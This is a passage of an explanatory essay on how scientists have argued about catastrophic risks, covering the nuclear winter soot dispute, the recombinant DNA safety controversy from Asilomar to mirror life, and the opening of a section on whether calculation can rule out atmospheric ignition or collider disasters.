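The inputs are round numbers for illustration, but many studies of such a war do assume about 5 million tonnes.

Suppose that each of the five factors could be half or twice the value given. If all five are half as large, the soot comes to only 0.15 million tonnes, which would hardly affect the climate. If all five are twice as large, it comes to 156 million tonnes, roughly what modellers assume for an all-out war between the United States and Russia. The higher figure is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times the lower one.

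Five errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent and each is typically a factor of two, they partly cancel, and the combined error is typically a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7, in either direction. The estimate then ranges from about 1 to 23 million tonnes, which is still a twentyfold spread.

The errors may not be independent, though. A city with more to burn makes a hotter fire, which can lift smoke higher, so someone who underestimates the fuel may also underestimate how high the smoke rises. That would widen the spread. But a very dense fire may run short of oxygen and burn a smaller share of its fuel, which would narrow the spread.

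### The first forecasts

In 1982 Paul Crutzen, the ozone chemist, and John Birks calculated how much smoke forest fires would produce after a nuclear war. A year later Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan added burning cities and introduced the term "nuclear winter". Scientists call their paper TTAPS, after their initials. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, gives the main figures from both papers and a 1985 National Research Council report. A megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT, or about 67 Hiroshima bombs.

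| Study | Size of war (megatons) | Smoke (million tonnes) | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crutzen and Birks, 1982 | 5,750 or 10,000 | 200–400 | Noon sunlight in summer falls to between 1/2 and 1/150 of normal over half the Northern Hemisphere |
| TTAPS, 1983, main scenario | 5,000 | 225 | Land in the Northern Hemisphere cools to about −23°C |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 | 180 (20–650 across all scenarios) | Temperatures fall by 10–20°C within weeks |

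TTAPS also reported severe effects from as little as 100 megatons exploded over cities. But the group treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. They allowed for this only roughly, by assuming that the oceans would reduce cooling of continental interiors by about 30%.

In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research reported that a three-dimensional model with winds and ocean heat produced a milder and shorter cooling, more like a sudden autumn than a winter. They argued that the most apocalyptic version of the theory had become very unlikely. They did not call the cooling harmless, since a cold spell in the growing season can ruin a harvest without freezing the ground. An international review by SCOPE, a committee of the world's scientific unions, estimated cooling similar to the Research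 Council's estimate.

Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, were the theory's harshest critics. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) describes the feud between Sagan and Livermore's Edward Teller. Sagan argued that even an unanswered nuclear attack could ruin the attacker's own climate, so no sane government would launch one. Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". He did not deny that the planet might cool, but he argued that no one knew enough to say it would. Teller had a point about the smoke, at least. The top of the Research Council's range for smoke was more than thirty times the bottom, although part of that spread came from considering wars of different sizes.

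### What the Kuwait oil fires tested

Interest in nuclear winter was already fading with the Cold War when oil fires in Kuwait provided a possible test of the theory. In January 1991, as war with Iraq began, Sagan and Turco warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Other specialists expected only regional effects. Retreating Iraqi troops then set more than 600 wells on fire, and firefighters put out the last one in November.

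In 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells could disrupt farming in Asia. Under the thickest smoke it was dark at noon and several degrees colder than usual. But most of the smoke stayed below about 6 km and left the air within weeks, and Asian farming did not suffer. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

The sceptics were right about Kuwait, but the fires were a poor test of nuclear winter. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who studied the smoke from aircraft, estimated that the wells gave off about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. At that rate, the wells would have taken four years to produce 5 million tonnes. The fires also burned separately at hundreds of wells scattered across a desert, whereas a burning city can form one huge column of rising air.

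The Kuwait fires were evidence against one idea, that sunlight would heat low-lying smoke enough to lift it into the stratosphere. This matters more for TTAPS than for later studies, because only about 5% of the smoke in its main scenario started at stratospheric heights. Much of the rest had to stay aloft in air where rain could wash it out. The modellers expected very thick smoke to suppress the rain, but these fires were too small to show whether it would.

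### A smaller war

In 2007 Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and several colleagues revived the subject by asking what a war between India and Pakistan would do. They assumed that each country exploded fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. They also assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material per person in developed countries and, according to Hess (2020) in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, half that in developing countries. Their soot estimates for the same kind of attack ranged from 0.85 million tonnes in Israel to 5.2 million in China, mainly because some cities are much more crowded than others.

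Robock's group simulated the effect of 5 million tonnes of soot on the climate. The average surface temperature fell by 1.25°C and rainfall by about 10%, and the cooling lasted roughly ten years. In 2014 Michael Mills and colleagues used a more detailed model and found the coldest average temperatures in a thousand years. The soot also heated the upper stratosphere by more than 80°C, which sped up ozone destruction, and populated areas lost 20 to 50% of the ozone above them. For a war between the United States and Russia, modellers usually assume 150 million tonnes of soot. Robock and colleagues found that this would cool the Earth at least as much as the last ice age.

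Lili Xia, Robock and others extended the calculation to famine in 2022. They fed the temperature, sunlight and rainfall from climate models into models of crops and fisheries, then estimated how many people the remaining food could support. With 5 million tonnes of soot, about 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. With 150 million tonnes, the figure was more than 5 billion. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food, which is plausible after a nuclear war but greatly affects who starves. People might also change crops or ration food more effectively than the estimates assume.

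All of these consequences depend on the amount of soot assumed at the start. This is still true of recent work such as *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), which estimates sunburn and skin cancer from simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. Such studies help estimate how much harm a given amount of soot would do, but they can't help settle whether a war would produce that much.

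### Fuel

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, another laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, simulated the fires as well as the climate. They used the same war between India and Pakistan and the same climate model as Mills's group, but found no nuclear winter.

| | Mills's group, 2014 | Los Alamos, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
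| Burnable material per square centimetre | About 13–95 grams in the 50 main targets | About 1 gram |
| Type of fire | Firestorms | Large fires that do not become firestorms |
| Total soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Soot that gets above the weather | 60–70% reaches the stratosphere within weeks | 0.20–0.24 million tonnes rises above 12 km |
| Effect on climate | Severe cooling for more than a decade | Small effects, limited to the first five years |

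When the Los Alamos team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot at the height that Mills had used, the surface cooled by up to 2°C, much as in the earlier studies. So the two groups hardly disagree about how the climate would respond to a given amount of high-altitude soot, but their estimates of that amount differ by a factor of roughly 15.

The totals of 5 and 3.7 million tonnes are close, even though the Los Alamos fires had far less fuel, because the Los Alamos team assumed that everything that burned turned into soot. The team later said that this assumption overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100.

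Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen criticised the study in 2019, chiefly over fuel. The Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb of Atlanta, which is a poor substitute for the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. The critics calculated that the part of the suburb a bomb of this size would burn had only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre. A *firestorm*, in which many fires merge and pull in air from all sides, needs about 4 grams. It also needs light winds, an area of at least 1.3 square kilometres and half the buildings in that area burning at once. Parts of Hamburg, where bombing caused a firestorm in 1943, had 12 to 47 grams of fuel per square centimetre.

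The Los Alamos team replied by running the simulation with more fuel. At 4 grams the soot doubled, and at 72 grams it was only about six times the original amount, because the fire ran short of oxygen. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) they agreed that they had not simulated a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete, and the blast would knock them down and smother the fires with rubble.

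The Los Alamos team's strongest argument concerns how fiercely cities would burn. The firestorms of the Second World War burned cities that contained a lot of wood, and in Hamburg and Dresden, conventional bombs had not flattened everything first. Atomic bombing caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, probably because of Nagasaki's hills. Studies that assume a hundred firestorms therefore describe something close to the worst case. But concrete buildings are full of furniture, plastics and paper, and no one has measured how well these burn under rubble after a nuclear blast. The Los Alamos team has shown only that the fires might be much weaker than Robock and Toon assume.

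### How high the smoke rises

The other main disagreement is about water vapour. When damp air rises and cools, its vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the air higher. The Los Alamos simulation used dry air, so it left out this heat. The Los Alamos team agreed that the question needed more research, but pointed out that condensation also makes rain, which might remove more soot than the 20% that Mills's group assumed.

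In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Livermore simulated the smoke plumes with moisture included. If the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. If they burned 16 grams per square centimetre in a hundred simultaneous firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The soot affected sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. When the simulation left out the heat from condensation, the smoke settled at about 8 km instead of 15.

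Later simulations of a fire like the one at Los Alamos gave a similar answer. In dry air the smoke stopped at about 5 km, but at 70% humidity it reached 12 km, the bottom of the stratosphere in that model. Humidity matters because, without the heat released by condensation, a plume must be about 60°C hotter than the surrounding air at a height of 1 km to reach the tropical stratosphere. Even in the most favourable simulated firestorms, the difference was only about half that. These simulations did not include rain washing out the soot, so they show that smoke can rise high enough but not how much would remain.

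The critics of Los Alamos seem to be right about moisture, so the 2018 result for high-altitude soot is probably too low for any city that has a firestorm. The argument about fuel is still open, and it matters a lot because in the Livermore study one gram gives no cooling, while 16 grams gives several years of it.

### Smoke from burning forests

Large wildfires are the closest natural analogue. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia created their own thunderclouds, which carried smoke to about 12 km. Pengfei Yu, Toon, Robock and colleagues reported in 2019 that the smoke then rose to 23 km within two months, because its black particles absorbed sunlight and warmed the air around them. Satellites still detected it more than eight months after the fires. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose to about 35 km.

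These fires confirmed that damp air can carry smoke to the edge of the stratosphere and that sunlight can then lift it further, two steps previously supported mostly by models. Kuwait's smoke never got high enough for sunlight to lift it much further.

Wildfires have not confirmed the whole theory. The Canadian smoke disappeared about 40% faster than a standard model predicted, because chemical reactions destroyed some of its organic particles. Only about 2% of the smoke was black carbon, the part that absorbs most sunlight, and no one knows what the share would be if a modern city burned. The fires also produced too little smoke to cool the world noticeably. The Los Alamos team cites forest fires and volcanoes as support for its own conclusion, but under either theory, a few hundred thousand tonnes of mostly pale wildfire smoke in the stratosphere would have little effect on global temperature.

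The cities that burned in 1945 don't help much either. Robock and Brian Zambri estimated that fires in 69 Japanese cities sent up about half a million tonnes of soot. This might have cooled the world slightly, but not by enough to stand out from ordinary variation in the patchy wartime records.

### Do scientists' positions follow their employers?

Ross, a historian, argues that this dispute has always divided scientists by institution. Those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. If the smoke from a successful first strike would starve the attacker, the threat of such a strike is less credible, and the case for the weapons that the laboratories are paid to design is weaker. Ross also complains that laboratory scientists do not collaborate with the university groups, who learn about the laboratories'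 work from conferences and publications.

Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos told a National Academies committee in 2023 that scientists should be "very even handed" about nuclear winter because it affects national security. Ross replies, with good reason, that preferring moderate estimates over severe ones, whatever the evidence, is itself a bias.

But the pattern has important exceptions. The Livermore group found cooling when it assumed enough fuel. In the 1980s Robert Malone's group at Los Alamos showed in simulations that sunlight could lift smoke above the rain and keep it in the atmosphere much longer. The Los Alamos team of 2018 also published the runs in which 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the planet, which would be odd if it was trying to play down the danger. Ross cites no private admissions like those in the tobacco companies' files.

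Scientists on the other side have commitments too. Robock and Toon have argued publicly against nuclear weapons for years, and Robock was the lead author of an opinion article called *How Fear of Nuclear Winter has Helped Save the World, So Far* (2022). Ross accepts that neither side was politically neutral. If we discount the laboratories' results because of motives, we should also discount the universities' results, which would leave very little research. It is better to answer the arguments, as with Fisher's objections on smoking.

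The clearest effect of an institution on the results may have been the choice of which city to model. According to Hess, the Los Alamos team chose Atlanta partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to model an attack on a foreign city. The choice gave the team good data on a place with very little to burn, and it probably influenced the result more than anyone's views on nuclear strategy did.

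The estimates still differ because no one has measured the fuel in the relevant cities, the soot from burning modern buildings or the behaviour of fires in rubble. Without those measurements, scientists can defend quite different values. Their general outlook probably influences which values they choose, but who they work for does not explain why the dispute has lasted so long.

The uncertainty matters less for a very large war. Modellers usually get their 150 million tonnes of soot from about 4,400 warheads. The largest scenario that the National Academies' committee considered has 2,000, which would produce about 68 million tonnes at the same rate. If only a tenth of that reached the stratosphere, it would still exceed the 5 million tonnes that cooled the planet in both groups' models. This rough estimate would be too high if many of the warheads hit missile silos instead of cities. But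 someone who doubts that a regional war would cause a nuclear winter has much less reason to doubt that a war between the United States and Russia would.

### Two new panels

Congress asked for the review in a defence law for 2021, and a National Academies committee published it in June 2025. The committee heard from both sides, including Robock, Toon, Reisner and Dubey, and some members saw classified material for a separate first phase. It divided the problem into six steps, from how a war is fought to how societies respond. It judged that scientists understand the climate step fairly well, and that they understand fire and emissions, and the effects on people, least.

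The committee criticised both assumptions that make nuclear winter more likely and assumptions that make it less likely. Many older studies assumed far more weapons than countries now have, and some assumed that every weapon would be fired. The committee considered it more realistic to assume that about half would be. It also found that most models of rising smoke could not properly represent moisture, clouds and rain. It recommended better maps of what would burn in cities, measurements of real smoke, and projects in which several groups run their models on the same scenario and compare results.

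The 2025 committee did no modelling and did not estimate soot or cooling. The 1985 panel had estimated both, with far worse models. The 2025 committee was probably right that its evidence could not support a precise figure, but its report gives governments no estimate of how likely nuclear winter is, not even a wide range. The committee also declined to say which of its many recommendations should come first.

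Its warning that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain is correct when researchers estimate each step separately. But one observation can sometimes cover several steps. The Canadian wildfires tested the smoke's rise, its heating by the sun and its survival in the stratosphere all at once. Burning a few condemned concrete buildings and measuring the soot would show both how much burns and what the smoke is made of.

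Little of this work is under way. The announcement of Toon's October 2026 lecture at Stanford University, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), criticises the lack of a federal research programme in response to the review and describes measurements of smoke from burning buildings as non-existent. Uhl, Cook and colleagues (2025), with Robock and Toon among the co-authors, began to fill one gap in *COMBUST* by mapping the burnable material in American buildings and vehicles in squares 250 metres across. A similar map of South Asia would be more relevant to the dispute with Los Alamos.

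The UN General Assembly set up a separate panel in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it, and the United States abstained. The last UN study of the subject appeared in 1988. The panel has 21 experts in fields from atmospheric science to economics and will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a web page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It heard from governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026, had a session scheduled in Geneva for September, and was still at work in November.

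Governments and campaigners may trust this panel more than a review paid for by the US nuclear weapons agency, but its co-deputy chair said what he hoped it would find before it had reviewed the evidence. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters when the panel began work that he hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", as The Japan Times reported. No published estimate supports a claim that strong. The Surgeon General's committee of 1962 left out anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, which made its conclusion harder to dismiss. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons will find it easy to dismiss a severe finding if a panel member announced it in advance.

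The panel will also work largely from existing papers. It can compare the assumptions of Robock's group with those of Los Alamos, and it could publish a range of soot estimates, which the National Academies' committee did not do. But it cannot learn from those papers how a modern concrete city burns.

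## What ended the dispute over recombinant DNA?

By 1973 biologists could easily do recombinant DNA experiments, but they feared that the experiments might create a new disease. Some of them asked their colleagues to stop, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, introduced strict safety rules. Five years later it exempted most of the work from the rules.

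*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Talbot explains the method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. Scientists cut a loop open with an enzyme and use the same enzyme to cut up DNA from another species, such as a frog. A piece of frog DNA can then join the loop and close it again. The scientists put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, and the bacterium has thousands of its own genes.

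The usual host is *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a hospital patient in the 1920s.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The dispute began over an experiment that was planned but never done. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to the DNA of simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, called Berg to object. Many people had already received SV40 by accident in polio vaccine, apparently without getting more cancer, but a gut bacterium that carried the virus's genes might multiply and spread. Berg postponed that part of the work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), who ran NIH during most of the controversy.

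In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen demonstrated a much easier way to join DNA, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The Academy put Berg in charge of the study. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other laboratories were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

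The second type could cause cancer only if the bacterium escaped and survived in someone's gut, or passed its plasmid to another bacterium that could. The viral DNA would then have to get from the bacterium into human cells and make them cancerous. Berg's group had almost no data on these steps and admitted that its concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The request had no legal force, and many scientists protested. But everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

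### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Most were molecular biologists, who knew more about genes than about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked the members of one expert panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for participants to take in such details.

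They also faced a circular problem, because they needed experiments to find out whether the experiments were dangerous. Their answer was containment. Physical containment keeps microbes inside the laboratory with equipment such as sealed cabinets. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, championed *biological containment*, which means using microbes too weak to survive if they get out.

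On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for any harm and that the government might step in. The next morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. Four or five voted against the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions.

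The organisers set out the agreement in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Under the agreement, containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as knowledge improved. The scientists still considered some experiments too dangerous to do at all, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and even less about whether added DNA would help them survive. So the scientists agreed on how to work without agreeing on how large the danger was.

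Critics objected to who was deciding. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists were not capable of "wisely regulating this development alone". The group's *Gene Implantation* complains that the people who called for the pause were nearly all directors of research. It argues for five or ten years of slow, careful work, saying the benefits would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20. That is hard to accept for a medicine, since some patients would die waiting. But the complaint about research directors was fair, because they had careers at stake and the people who might catch a new disease had no vote.

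### The rules and the Cambridge review

The NIH guidelines, released on 23 June 1976, set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, and P2 added safety cabinets for some procedures. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed only inwards. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant the ordinary K-12 strain. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature, and show that it could hardly survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required still more evidence. The guidelines specified a physical and a biological level for each kind of experiment. They also banned the most dangerous experiments and any deliberate release into the environment.

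The rules applied only to laboratories with NIH funding, though other federal agencies adopted them and most companies said they would comply. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA research, some of which would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

Some cities acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied it. The board's seven members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed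 in February 1977.

The board could not determine how likely an accident was, but it only had to judge whether the precautions were good enough for the neighbours. Its members had no stake in the research, so residents had more reason to trust their answer than the same answer from Harvard.

### Could K-12 start an epidemic?

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease joined molecular biologists for a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a bacterium that causes epidemics. After fifty years in laboratories, K-12 had lost traits that wild strains need to settle in a healthy gut. A bacterium also needs many separate traits to cause an epidemic, and an added gene would supply one at most. Researchers had even tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from harmful bacteria.

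Fredrickson notes that one of the Asilomar panels had already made similar calculations in 1975. Falmouth differed partly because people who understood epidemics had time to consider such calculations.

The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported the agreement to NIH in a letter of 14 July 1977. Ten days later The New York Times ran an article headlined "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The full papers did not appear until 1978. Two participants, Richard Goldstein and Bruce Levin, objected that Gorbach's summary passed over an unsettled question, whether K-12 could transfer its plasmids to wild bacteria that do live in the gut. They had a good point, because the weakness of a plasmid's first host is only a partial safeguard if the plasmid can move to another.

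Recombinant DNA research itself produced another reassuring result. In 1977 scientists discovered that the genes of animals and plants often contain stretches of DNA, now called introns, that the cell has to cut out of its working copy before it can make a protein. Bacteria can't do this, so a random piece of animal DNA is unlikely to make them produce an animal protein. This reduces the risk of accidents but not of deliberate harm, because scientists can build genes without introns. They built one the same year, and *E. coli* used it to make a human hormone.

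### The polyoma experiments

Mark Israel, Hardy Chan, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH published the most direct test of the original fear in March 1979. They worked in a P4 laboratory with polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40. Polyoma infects mice very easily, which gave the feared event a good chance of happening, and the infection is simple to detect.

The researchers first put the complete DNA of the virus into plasmids and the plasmids into weakened K-12. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none became infected. Injecting the intact plasmids did not infect mice either. But the viral DNA did cause infection when they cut it out of the plasmids before injecting it. This check showed that the viral genes still worked and that being inside the plasmid had made them harmless.

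They then put polyoma's DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A single copy again infected no mice. With two copies joined end to end, some injected mice became infected, though far less readily than with polyoma itself. Polyoma's DNA is normally a circle, and scientists have to cut it open to insert it. Two copies in a row contain one complete, unbroken set of genes, and a mouse cell can recombine the copies to release a working circle.

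Most specialists concluded that putting a tumour virus into *E. coli* made it much less dangerous. Critics, including Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon in *Nature* that year, replied that the experiments had not assessed all the risks. The phage result showed that at least one form of recombinant DNA could carry an infection. The researchers had also tested only one virus in one species of bacterium.

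Testing for infection may not have been the most sensitive way to detect a cancer risk, either. *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* (1980) reports that plasmids with the whole polyoma genome, or with only one of two fragments of it, made rat cells in a dish behave like tumour cells. A virus needs all its genes to spread from cell to cell but only some of them to make a cell cancerous, so a plasmid that cannot infect a mouse might still cause a tumour.

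However, the rat cells received purified DNA directly. In the feared epidemic, living bacteria would have to deliver the DNA, and the mouse experiments produced no evidence that bacteria could do so. The critics had shown that people who handle purified tumour-virus DNA should be careful, but had done little to revive the fear of contagious cancer.

### When the rules were relaxed

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, gives the date of each change to the rules.

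| Date | Evidence | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | | NIH issues the guidelines |
| June 1977 | Falmouth workshop on K-12 | |
| December 1978 | | NIH lowers most containment levels and exempts the experiments it considers safest |
| March 1979 | Polyoma results in mice | |
| January 1980 | | NIH lowers containment for many K-12 experiments, and many scientists no longer have to notify it |
| November 1980 | | NIH lowers containment for other host cells |
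| July 1981 | | NIH exempts most work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and with a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | | NIH simplifies the rules but keeps them compulsory for laboratories it funds |

NIH's first large relaxation of its rules came 18 months after Falmouth but about two months before the polyoma results appeared in print. NIH officials may well have heard the results early, since their own scientists did the work. But NIH had published a draft of the looser rules in September 1977, so the polyoma experiments cannot have been the original reason for the change.

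### Three explanations

Scientists usually say that evidence ended the dispute, and this fits the order of events fairly well. NIH relaxed the rules most for K-12, the bacterium specialists knew most about, and did so after Falmouth. Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm also changed their minds. In October 1977 one signer of the 1974 letter wrote that the available evidence no longer supported the original concern. But the evidence was mainly expert judgement about K-12, not new experiments on the feared event. It was weaker for the other host cells that NIH included in the later changes.

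A second explanation is that people relaxed because nothing went wrong. By about 1978, researchers had done more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, and by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones.

The early part of this record was weaker evidence than it may have seemed. If each study has a probability *p* of causing visible harm, the chance that *n* independent studies all pass safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 250 safe studies rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1.2% per study, and a risk that size is far too high for something that might start an epidemic. A million safe experiments would lower the limit to about 3 in a million. But experiments in the same laboratory with the same strain are not really independent, and a cancer that takes twenty years to develop would not have shown up by 1983.

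The safe record also came from contained experiments, and the rules banned the experiments that scientists considered most dangerous. The record is therefore good evidence that contained work was safe, but weaker evidence that containment was unnecessary.

The third explanation is that powerful groups closed the question early. The historian Susan Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the dispute ended because of the interests of governments, companies and scientists, not because technical problems had been solved. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge citizens' board, made a related case in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). On their account, the scientists in charge narrowed a broad debate about a new technology to a question they could answer, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and then treated the answer as if it settled the rest. Park and Thacher (1977),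 in *Dealing With Experts*, had already warned that the scientists' careers and business interests might not match the public's interest.

There is good evidence that these interests played a part. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the Boyer–Cohen method before Asilomar, and Berg was horrified to find out. Wright cites minutes of a meeting between federal health officials and drug manufacturers in October 1978, two months before the first relaxation. The signer who changed his mind in 1977 did so in a letter opposing a bill to regulate the research, so he was defending his field, though he may also have been sincere.

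Britain's advisory group on recombinant DNA included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy, although scientists in both countries had the same evidence. After that, worries about foreign competition grew and the two policies became similar again. The evidence was therefore compatible with more than one set of rules.

But interests alone do not explain the outcome. Molecular biologists had the same professional interest in freedom to work in 1974, when they stopped their own experiments. They also did not get everything they wanted later. In 1981 David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version that kept them compulsory. And if K-12 posed a serious danger that commercial pressure had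 hidden, decades of industrial use would probably have exposed it.

The three explanations fit different parts of the dispute. Sound argument ended the fear that K-12 would cause an epidemic, and the long safe record later confirmed that the argument was right. Interests probably explain why NIH moved so quickly to other organisms, and why few people in authority kept asking about plasmids that move between bacteria. Officials mostly stopped discussing the wider questions, such as who should control the technology and what it should be for, without answering them.

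### What the scientists left out in 1975

The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people (Grace, 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*), because a meeting of biologists could agree on laboratory safety in four days but not on those subjects. The Biological Weapons Convention also seemed to have dealt with weapons. It took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

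The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, which had recently started a large secret weapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, but decided that the treaty already covered it. The ban would have applied only to laboratories with American funding, so it could not have stopped the Soviet programme. Still, the containment rules relied on everyone wanting to prevent an escape, and they offered no protection against people who wanted to cause one. Baltimore has said that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones, which suggests that recombinant DNA added less to this danger than some people feared.

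In February 2025, fifty years after the first meeting, about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar. This time the programme included weapons, artificial intelligence in biology, and the release of engineered organisms into the environment, which the 1976 guidelines had banned. When someone asked whether the US Environmental Protection Agency had a framework for measuring the environmental risks, they were told it did not. One scientist offered to drink his engineered microbes to prove that they were safe, much as a researcher in 1975 had reported swallowing his. Drinking a microbe is at best evidence that it does not quickly make most people ill, and is not evidence of what it would do in a river.

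The new concern most like the original one was *mirror life*. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove, but life uses only one form of each. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The same resistance to breakdown might make a bacterium built entirely from mirror molecules very dangerous, because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise or digest it. Dozens of leading researchers had published a warning about such bacteria a few months before the meeting, though no one had yet built one.

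A mirror bacterium might be harmless, for example because most of the food available to it would have the wrong form. But the arguments that ended the fear of K-12 would not settle whether it is. The specialists at Falmouth had fifty years of experience with K-12, and the polyoma researchers could test a mouse virus that was already common in nature. No one has any experience with a mirror bacterium, and it has no natural analogue. A direct test would require building the organism first, and if it escaped, the harm might be irreversible.

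Some participants at the 2025 meeting wanted a ban, while others wanted rules for responsible research. The meeting had no final vote, so they did not have to choose. The organisers published every statement that about 30 people supported, 27 in all.

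## Can calculation settle the fear that a collider could destroy the Earth?

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb, like anyone worried about mirror bacteria, could not test for the disaster they feared without risking it. In the 1940s some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and release enough heat to keep the reaction going until the whole atmosphere had burned. They answered this by calculation. Hot air loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. Emil Konopinski and colleagues set out the analysis in a 1946 report, a year after the first test, and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a reaction. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their arguments convincing but notes that they left open a "distant probability"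 that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and that they wanted further work.

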